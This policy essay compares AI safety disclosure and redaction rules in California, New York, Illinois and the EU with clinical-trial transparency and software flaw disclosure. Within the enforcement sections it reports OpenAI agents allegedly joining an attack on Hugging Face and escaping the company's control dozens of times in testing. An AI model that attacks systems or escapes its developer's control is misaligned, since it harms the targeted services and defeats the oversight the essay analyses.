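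Illinois followed with SB 315. The law firm Akerman compares it to federal securities law, because it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and leaves the public to judge them. The comparison is useful but makes the law look stronger than it is, since investors can rely on a listed company's accounts partly because an outside auditor has examined them. An Illinois bill from 2025 would have required developers to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year to check whether they were following their own protocols and, to some extent, the redaction rules. Hattingh thought this was the most promising check in the four state bills he studied, but doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed trade secret claim.

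All three states let developers meet some of their duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. For California, that standard must be at least about as strict as the state's own rules on incident reporting, but it need not require developers to report to the state. If Congress or a federal agency creates such a standard, California could learn of fewer incidents than it does now.

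### The European Union

Under European law, a regulator sees more of the evidence. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

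Signatories may cut from those summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The exemption for commercial information is broader than California's trade secret exemption, since information can be commercially sensitive without being a trade secret. However, the AI Office can read both the private and public versions. It could notice if a public summary left out the uncertainty in a private estimate, as Anthropic did when it stated that its research was "not yet" twice as fast.

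Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Developers therefore have much less reason to withhold a passage from the AI Office than from their own websites, but the public has to trust officials who cannot disclose most of what they read.

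An outsider may have one way to object, through the EU's general law on access to documents. Under that law, an institution can refuse a request if releasing the document would harm commercial interests, unless the public interest in disclosure overrides them, and the applicant can challenge a refusal in court. Article 78 makes it unclear how far this would help someone asking for a model report.

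*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the duty to report depends on what counts as a "serious incident". The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that does little lasting damage may not meet this definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository for the Ruby programming language, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian health portal.

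The table compares the four regimes. Entries marked "2025 bill" describe the New York and Illinois proposals that Hattingh analysed, which differ from the laws those states later adopted.

| | Recipient | Public part | Grounds for redaction | Who can see the unredacted text | Who can challenge a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, for incidents and internal-use summaries | Safety framework and transparency report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody by express right | The Attorney General, by suing |
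| New York, RAISE Act | State authorities, for incidents | Safety framework | 2025 bill: trade secrets and public safety, among others | 2025 bill: attorney general and homeland security division, on request | 2025 bill: no procedure |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State authorities, for incidents | Safety framework | 2025 bill: trade secrets and public safety, among others | 2025 bill: attorney general on request, and a yearly auditor | 2025 bill: no procedure, though the auditor could comment |
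| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | AI Office | AI Office; possibly an outsider who requests the document |

### Redactions since January 2026

Anthropic's reports give the most concrete examples of how a developer describes its redactions, and the labels only loosely match the grounds listed in SB 53. The February 2026 sabotage report labels one of its five redactions "public safety reasons", which is a permitted ground, and the other four "intellectual property protection", which is not quite one. Many of the figures missing from the August risk report are labeled "sensitive", which is not quite a permitted ground either.

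Anthropic may not have broken the law, even over the passage in which METR found no intellectual property. That passage might still have qualified as a trade secret, and the clause may not cover these reports because they contain much more than the summaries SB 53 requires. But a reader who saw only the label would not have known there was anything to question.

System cards more often leave details out from the start, such as test questions or the method behind a score. Such omissions probably don't count as redactions under SB 53, so a count of redactions would miss much of what companies withhold.

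### Enforcement

In an early allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company chooses its own safety plan and only has to follow it and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce an investigation.

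The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published commitments to compare with its conduct. SB 53 is supposed to work this way. Such comparisons also give a company a reason to make fewer or vaguer commitments next time.

State officials said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the Act, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer is reportable only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

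California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

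The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. If that is right, a stricter definition of an incident would not have been enough. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report.

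Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that a state with investigative powers can learn of many incidents that a company has not made public. But the complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public material and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". The state has yet to prove its allegations. If they are accurate, laws that give officials a right to see unredacted text will also need to set a deadline for companies to provide it and a penalty if they don't.

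### Hattingh's two remedies

Hattingh's central objection to the state bills is that a developer could follow them exactly and still leave the public uninformed. He imagines a company that invents a very efficient way of testing a model, which any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The company could lawfully redact the whole procedure without abusing the exemption, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. Companies could also abuse the exemption, and Hattingh points to contested claims of trade secrecy over fracking chemicals, workforce diversity figures and the algorithms that American courts use in sentencing.

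He also worries that an unlimited exemption today will teach companies to expect secrecy, which would strengthen their takings claims against a stricter law later. The risk grows as other legislatures copy the exemption. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which also feature in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It reports that legislators are drawing on these laws for a possible federal bill.

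Hattingh's more important remedy is a public-interest limit, which would bar developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Other grounds for redaction would remain, so a company could still remove a passage that would help someone build a weapon. A legislature could also name things that always stay secret, such as model weights. Outside AI, California's Public Resources Code already denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require disclosure of safety information about storage tanks even if it is a trade secret.

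His other remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the attorney general with its reasons.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or propose another way to tell the public what it needs to know.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

In the invented biology test, people with the model averaged 64 and people without it averaged 41. If the developer published the 64 but redacted the 41 as a trade secret, SB 53 would require it to add a line saying it had removed comparison data, and the matter would probably end there. Under Hattingh's procedure, the attorney general would ask what a rival could do with the 41. The developer would struggle to answer, because the figure measures how untrained people perform using only the internet, and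 it might offer to publish "about 40". The prompts would stay hidden on grounds of public safety.

Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after Hattingh's article appeared, and the law included neither remedy. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. One provision removed from the bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary of whether the developer was following its safety protocol.

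### The developers' case

CCIA argues that legislatures would do better to exempt anything containing trade secrets or other confidential information from disclosure than to make developers justify redactions. The argument has some merit, because a good description of a redaction can give away part of what it hides, as METR found with Anthropic's material. But under CCIA's rule, readers would not know that something was missing.

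Developers argue more persuasively that a company's wrongful redaction can be corrected the next year, while a secret is lost for good if an attorney general wrongly orders its publication. Few attorneys general employ people who can judge what a competitor would learn from a training measurement, and copies held by a state office could also leak. A careful statute could reduce these risks, though not remove them, by letting the developer appeal to a court before anything is published and by letting officials read the most valuable material on the company's premises.

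*Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, defends the basic design of the three state laws. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 authors led by Scott Singer, also supports starting with disclosure. It describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and reveal the evidence behind them, after which government bodies check the companies' claims. Two of the authors have since changed jobs, one moving to the Office of Emergency Services and the other to Anthropic.

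"Trust" is a fair description of SB 53, but the law gives the state few ways to verify what developers report. Officials receive summaries written by the developer and have no automatic right to see the underlying evidence. Ziosi et al. acknowledge that California must become better able to evaluate what it receives, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. That level of detail may matter more than the wording of the redaction clause.

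### Writing less down

A stricter redaction rule could lead companies to disclose less. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments a company carries out under its own framework, so a developer that expected to lose disputes over redactions could shorten the framework, run fewer formal assessments, or discuss worrying results in meetings without recording them. Bonta's lawsuit gives the developer's lawyers a reason to recommend this, because OpenAI gave his office a count of more than 80 incidents and that count appeared on the third page of the complaint.

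A company can limit its written records only so far, because engineers need written test results to decide which safeguards a model requires, and a developer with no records would find it hard to defend itself after a disaster. Reluctance to put things in writing would probably have the strongest effect on candid judgments, such as a researcher's note that a test was too easy, which are often more informative than the test score.

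Hattingh's public-interest limit does not solve this problem because, as he acknowledges, developers would keep considerable freedom over what to put in their protocols and how to phrase it. Preventing a company from redacting a comparison score achieves nothing if the company never has to include one. The limit would work much better alongside a minimum list of contents, such as the score, the comparison, the number of attempts and the threshold for concern. The "specific detail" that California's legislators deleted could have been the basis for such a list.

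Companies would be less reluctant to put things in writing if officials could read the full text in confidence than if it were published, though they would still worry about lawsuits. California could adopt the provision in the 2025 New York bill that let officials request the full text, and also give them the power to object. The workload may not be large if Anthropic's five redactions in the sabotage report are typical.

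After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the Act (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it backed bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

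Newsom proposed going further on 18 November 2026. His proposal includes baseline safety standards, emergency power to shut down AI systems, a cap on recursive self-improvement and mandatory third-party oversight, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The oversight could fill the gap in SB 53 if the overseers are allowed to read the unredacted documents and tell the public when a redaction is unjustified.

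## Clinical trials: how drug companies' results were opened

Drug companies have long worked under the kind of outside oversight that Newsom proposed for AI. They must show a regulator their evidence before they can sell a medicine. For decades, though, regulators kept most of that evidence confidential, and doctors saw only what the companies chose to publish. Journals, legislators and courts have since made much of it public, which has let researchers measure what had been hidden.

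### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and several colleagues published the results of searching medical journals for each trial in the agency's files. A company seeking FDA approval must register with the agency every trial it intends to rely on, so the files include trials that went badly. Turner's team treated them as the complete list of trials.

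The list covered 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. The FDA had found a statistically significant benefit in 38 of the trials, and companies had published all but one of those. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports 23 unpublished trials in total, so 22 of the other 36 were never published.

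Researchers measure an antidepressant's effect as the gap between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the spread of patients' scores. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals but 0.31 in the FDA's data. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* notes that the published figure was 32% too high. The effect in the FDA's data was 41% smaller than in the journals for nefazodone and 10% smaller for fluoxetine (Prozac), even though the journals had covered every fluoxetine trial. The articles had reported some analyses and left out others.

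*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the 74, for a total of 105. The FDA had judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Companies published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others, but ten of those 25 were reported as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced a trial's main measure with a secondary one. As a result, 62 of the 77 published trials appeared positive, compared with 53 of all 105 in the FDA's files.

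Companies seem to have improved. Subtracting the older trials from the larger set suggests that they published about 11 of the 16 disappointing trials of newer drugs, compared with 14 of 36 for older drugs. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) also found less distortion for the newer drugs. The problem may never have been as bad for other kinds of drug. In *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, only four of 24 trials were missing from the journals, and the published effect was only slightly higher than the effect in the FDA's data. None of the four missing trials had favoured the drug, but with so few trials this could be chance.

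### Study 329

A published article can misdescribe its own data, which a count of missing trials does not detect. Study 329, sponsored by SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on 275 adolescents with depression. The 2001 article on the study implied that the drug was safe and effective for them. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company wrote every draft, with limited input from the named authors. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine off-label, meaning for a use the regulator had not approved.

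New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. GSK settled and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. In 2015 independent researchers published a reanalysis of one GSK trial, having obtained the case report forms, the original records on each patient, for 34% of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes how they decided that the original team had filed some adverse events under the wrong heading, such as "mood lability" in place of the more serious "suicidality". This was the worst problem, and a summary would probably not have exposed it. The researchers concluded that the trial had not shown the drug to be effective or safe.

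The amount of detail outsiders need depends on what they want to check. The trial's main result fits in a table, but finding a mislabelled harm requires the underlying records. Old articles also continue to affect later research. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which pooled the evidence on adolescents, still had to examine how far older trials with serious data problems were influencing the estimates.

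### Tamiflu

Many governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had accepted this claim in a 2006 review. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the claim rested on an article pooling ten trials, eight of which had never appeared in a journal.

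The Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for its clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) calls these reports the most complete record of how a company planned and carried out a trial and what it found. Roche first offered the data under a confidentiality agreement whose existence the reviewers would also have had to keep secret, a term that OpenAI's departing staff were asked to accept years later. The reviewers did not sign, and in 2012 they still had not obtained the full set of reports from Roche. They also blamed regulators, who had treated the reports as confidential too.

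Roche handed over the reports in 2013, after a long public campaign by the medical journal BMJ. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) based *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* on the full reports instead of journal articles. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 and made nausea and vomiting more common, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

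The argument continued. Penttinen and Catchpole (2016), in *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*, described a "heated public debate" and reported that European countries generally still recommended such drugs for patients ill enough to need hospital care. Those patients differ from the mostly healthy people in the trials, so the policy does not plainly contradict the review. Other people can now join the dispute because the BMJ put Roche's reports in an open database. A 2023 review, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, took the reports from that database without needing Roche's permission.

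### Registration before results

The first part of the remedy was registration. Before a trial recruits anyone, its sponsor enters it in a public register, stating which patients it will study and which outcome will count as success. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. In 2007, the US Congress made registration compulsory for many trials, though the law lets sponsors register up to 21 days after the first patient joins.

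Registration matters more than the later steps because nobody can ask for the results of a trial they don't know about. Suppose a company runs six trials of a drug, two of them succeed, and it publishes only those two. Without a register, a doctor sees only the two successes. A register also shows her the four other trials, which finished years ago and have posted no results. She still doesn't know what they found, but she knows to distrust the two published ones, and a journalist or regulator knows which results to ask for.

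An entry in the register also fixes the trial's main measure, so a reader can catch the kind of swap that made failed antidepressant trials look successful. The company gives up very little secrecy, because competitors learn that the trial exists and roughly what it is for, but not its results.

### Deadlines and how well companies meet them

The 2007 law also requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's public register, within a year of completing a trial. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* explains that the requirement generally covers trials of FDA-regulated products that have an American site, have the FDA's permission to test an unapproved product, or use a product exported from the United States. Phase 1 trials, the small early ones, are exempt. Sponsors must report the main and secondary outcomes and the adverse events, whether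 or not a journal publishes them.

Congress passed the law long before it had much effect. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker at the University of Oxford, dates the law's effective start to trials due after January 2018. In spring 2026, the FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the rules still had no results posted. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

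The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but the reminders also went to publicly funded researchers, who have no share price to protect. Neglect is a likelier explanation for their missing results, and probably for much of the safety research that AI developers never write up. A register shows which results are missing, whether they were suppressed or neglected, so outsiders can ask for them without first proving a motive.

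The FDA can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day for overdue trial results, so a sponsor one year late could in theory owe $3.65 million. But RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* reported that the agency's website showed no such fines in the previous five years. The FDA tends to send letters instead, such as the notices of noncompliance it sent to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

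European law also generally requires results within a year. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that only 48% of trials posted results by the legal deadline. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, says that fewer than 10% of the trials now due are missing results, according to Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*. These figures can both be right because trials that reported late no longer count as missing. Some sponsors also have extensions that outsiders cannot see.

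The EMA began publishing its figures after 20 health groups complained in June 2026. Until shortly before then, one national regulator could not even identify which results were overdue. Bruckner, who campaigns for trial reporting, praises the agency for choosing a measure that could embarrass it. But he points out that regulators do not seem to check whether the documents contain what the law requires, and earlier research found that some lacked basic outcome data.

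Sponsors appear to do better when a regulator has asked for a particular study. According to the July 2026 RAPS article *Study*, companies completed the follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten of the approved drugs that had them, and made most of the results public.

### Who decides what is confidential

Posted results are summaries, so people need the clinical study reports to check them as the Tamiflu reviewers did. Companies said these reports were full of commercial secrets, but in 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing the ones that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug.

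Under the policy, information is commercially confidential if it is not already public and its release could undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. That sounds broad, but the EMA applies it narrowly. It starts from the position that clinical reports are generally not confidential, and makes the company argue for each exception:

1. The company sends the EMA the report with its proposed redactions marked, and a reason for each one.
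2. The EMA goes through the document passage by passage and accepts or rejects each proposal. It does not accept a general statement that competitors would benefit.
3. The company can reply, and if the EMA still disagrees, the company has time to ask a court to intervene before publication.
4. The EMA publishes the report, without details that would identify patients.

In the first year, the agency published more than a million pages, and commercial redactions remained on only a tiny fraction of them. Anyone who downloads a report has to agree not to use it to get a rival product approved.

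Publishing trial results takes a lot of staff. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed in 2023. The public lost access to most new results for five years without any company having to win an argument about trade secrets.

PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the EMA from releasing a report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD tried to block the release of toxicology studies of a flea treatment for dogs. Both argued that such reports should be presumed confidential as a whole. One of the EU Court of Justice's legal advisers agreed with them, but in January 2020 the court ruled for the EMA in both cases. Under the rulings, a company must identify the passages it wants to protect and explain how releasing each one would harm it. That harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical.

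The US Supreme Court had ruled the other way seven months earlier, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask how much individual shops took in food stamps. The Act exempts "confidential" commercial information, and since 1974 courts had generally treated information as confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

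To keep an embarrassing trial report secret, a company has to show under the European test how a rival could exploit it, while under the American test it may only have to show that it always keeps such reports confidential. Congress told agencies in 2016 to withhold information only where they foresee harm from releasing it, so *Argus Leader* doesn't guarantee secrecy. But an American agency that promises confidentiality to get data may be giving up the public's best chance of seeing it.

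### The letters that reject a drug

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter listing what is wrong. For years the public heard about these letters mostly from the companies. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the FDA treated the letters as confidential because they often contain trade secrets or other sensitive information. In Europe, the EMA already had to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, as Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) noted.

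Peter Lurie, then a senior FDA official, had access to both the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs and the companies' press releases. He and his colleagues took all 61 of the letters that the agency's drug centre first issued to applicants between August 2008 and June 2013, split them into 687 statements, and looked for each statement in the company's press release. Their study, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), found matches for 93 statements, or 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

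The 14% figure makes companies look somewhat worse than they were, although leaving out the deaths is harder to excuse. Press releases are short, and many of the 687 statements concerned details that few readers would want. When the FDA asked for a new clinical trial, which takes years and a great deal of money, 19 of 32 companies disclosed the request.

Companies disclosed even less about refusals that come earlier in the process, when the FDA declines to review an application at all. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that applicants had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 5% of the reasons the letters gave.

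The FDA considered publishing its rejection letters in 2010 but did not go ahead after industry objected. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also favoured the idea but dropped it. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he later said that the obstacle was the number of people needed to redact the letters, and never industry's objections.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters and called it "radical transparency". *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that the great majority were already public, because they concerned drugs that the agency had later approved. The September release mattered more because it contained 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications. The FDA also promised to release future letters promptly, with company names but without trade secrets or other confidential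 commercial information.

Some companies adjusted quickly. Disc, a biotechnology firm, published the rejection letter it had received when it announced the rejection in February 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. In April the FDA stopped releasing new letters after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, which wanted notice before publication so that it could contest redactions. That request is reasonable, and the EMA already gives companies a chance to contest redactions.

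A deeper objection is that the FDA may lack the power to publish these letters. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The government seemed to take the objection seriously. It said in July that it would propose a rule to give the policy a firmer legal basis, as BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported, but it resumed publication within days.

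In October the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cited Lurie's research and repeated the commitment to openness. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause on 12 November. But by 2 December the agency's website had two letters from later in November, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

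One of those letters, about a lung cancer drug, went to Summit Therapeutics. Summit had announced that the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer, and had noted that no approved treatment for the same condition had shown this. Investors can now compare that account with the letter. Hobbs advises companies to assume, when they write any press release, that readers will make that comparison.

New leadership could still drop the policy, and Makary, its main champion, has already left. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that Lurie went on to lead, made 32 recommendations for greater transparency at the FDA. It thinks that none of them definitely needs a new statute, but that 16 would benefit from one because the agency's authority is unclear.

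### What carries over to AI

Critics of the White House's secret testing framework and groups defending California against xAI have both compared AI with medicine. The comparison is useful, but drug regulators have several advantages that AI regulators lack.

Most importantly, **a regulator already holds the drug companies' data**. Turner and Lurie could both measure what companies left out because the FDA had a complete set of documents to compare with the public version. No official has a complete list of the dangerous capability tests that Anthropic or OpenAI has run. METR could compare Anthropic's private risk report with the public one only because Anthropic let it. Nobody can calculate an equivalent of Lurie's 14% for AI developers, so they may be much more candid than drug companies were, or less candid.

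**Approval also gives the regulator leverage.** A company that refuses to hand over a trial report cannot sell the drug, much as Monsanto could not sell a pesticide without submitting its data. AI developers need no such permission in the United States. A legislature can require them to report and fine those that don't, but the American results law shows that fines may achieve little if nobody collects them. Publishing each company's compliance record, as the EMA has begun to do for trials overall, would be cheaper than enforcing fines.

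Drug companies can disclose trial results because other laws still protect the product afterwards. A patent stops rivals from copying the drug. Data exclusivity stops them from relying on the company's trials to get their own version approved, for eight years in the EU and, for a new chemical, generally five in the United States. An AI developer that publishes a good method for drawing out a model's abilities has no comparable protection, and competitors can use the method immediately.

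Finally, **trial results seldom help an attacker**, so the EMA can publish nearly everything except patients' identities and a few commercial details. Publishing a complete report on an AI biology test would be much more dangerous.

Publishing full reports is therefore the drug-trial practice that transfers least well to AI. An official or an approved outside expert could instead read the reports in confidence, as regulators did with drug trials for decades. Relying on confidential review alone would carry a risk seen in the Tamiflu case, where regulators had much of the evidence for years while outside reviewers could not check the claims. The public would need at least the scores and an outline of each test, in something like the standard format researchers have proposed for biology tests.

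The EMA's way of handling redactions holds up better, and is close to what Hattingh proposed for California. A statute could borrow the European court's standard and allow redactions only where disclosure would cause a specific, foreseeable harm, with separate grounds for information that would help attackers and information that would help competitors. In the United States, the statute would also have to specify what the agency may publish. After *Argus Leader*, a federal body that tested models under a promise of secrecy could probably withhold the results from anyone who asked, even if they would not help a rival. The legislature would also have to fund enough staff, since understaffing stopped both Gottlieb and the EMA.

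Registration is the easiest step to copy, although AI tests are harder to list than drug trials. A trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee, so it is hard to run one unnoticed, but an engineer can run an AI test in an afternoon and repeat it with small changes all week. A register could cover only the tests that a company's safety framework relies on, studies with human participants, and agreements with outside evaluators, because a register of everything would be useless. Listing those agreements would have shown whether any company had quietly left METR's four-company pilot.

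The deadline would have to be much shorter than a year, because developers can replace a model within months. A register could also reveal that a company was working on a new ability, and that fact may itself be a trade secret. To avoid this, the developer could file a dated, sealed entry that became public when the model went on sale or after a fixed period, whichever came first.

In the invented biology test, the developer would have filed a short entry before recruiting its 60 volunteers. There it would have recorded that half of them would have the model, that experts would mark the plans out of 100, and that a gap of more than 15 points would count as significant help. The entry would have contained nothing useful to an attacker and very little useful to a competitor. When the gap turned out to be 23 points, the developer could still have kept the prompts and the elicitation method secret,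 but it could not have quietly dropped the test. If it had published its statement that the model "does not significantly assist" untrained people, anyone could have checked that claim against the 15-point threshold in the entry.

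## Software flaws: disclosure by deadline and protected reporting

A good report of a software flaw may tell readers how to break into millions of computers, so publishing it carries a risk that publishing most drug trial results does not. Security researchers argued for years about whom to tell and when. Most have settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a set time.

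### From full disclosure to the 45-day rule

Software makers generally wanted people who found flaws to stay silent until a fix was ready. Silence kept the details from attackers, but it also let a company delay the fix as long as it liked, since its customers did not know they were in danger. Advocates of full disclosure published everything at once, so that customers could protect themselves and the company would have to act. Attackers could also read the details, often before there was a fix.

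In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from finders to software makers, chose a middle course. It told readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, whether or not the maker had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). One critic, Alan Paller, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days for a patch helped "the bad guys", who did not need that long. He also doubted that CERT/CC could satisfy both camps.

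The compromise gives the company time to write a patch and lets the finder publish without the company's permission. People still argue about how long the deadline should be and how to handle flaws that nobody can fix quickly. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a deadline of 45 days, but allows an earlier or later date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the fix requires a change to a shared technical standard.

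### One Apple flaw under three rules

On 30 October 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported a flaw in part of macOS to Apple. Within days, the team had listed the report on its public page, *Reporting Transparency*, which gives the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, in this case 28 January 2027, but does not describe the flaw.

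Project Zero began publishing these notices in July 2025. Willis (2025) explained that when one company fixes a flaw, others that build its code into their own products can be slow to pass the fix on. A phone maker that uses another company's chips can now see that a flaw exists and ask about it. Willis expected the notices to draw attention to unfixed flaws, but argued that they would not help attackers, because Project Zero releases no technical details before the deadline.

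When Project Zero reported the macOS flaw, it followed a rule it called "90+30". Apple had 90 days to release a fix. If Apple met the deadline, Project Zero would publish the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. If Apple missed the deadline, Project Zero would publish on day 90.

A finder could have taken the same flaw to CERT/CC instead. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC's staff would first try to confirm the flaw and decide whether to take the case. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accepted this one, they would try to contact Apple and plan to publish the flaw 45 days after their first attempt, unless they negotiated another date.

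The table shows when the details would become public, assuming that CERT/CC had first contacted Apple on 30 October.

| Rule | If Apple releases a fix on 9 December | If Apple releases no fix |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, 45 days | 14 December | 14 December |
| Project Zero, 90+30 | 8 January | 28 January |
| Project Zero, new 90-day rule | 28 January | 28 January |

Project Zero announced on 13 November 2026 that it now publishes the details of a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not there is a fix. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers using AI can work out a flaw almost immediately by studying the patch, so holding back the details for another month achieves little. Somebody else is also more likely to find the same flaw while the maker is still working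 on it.

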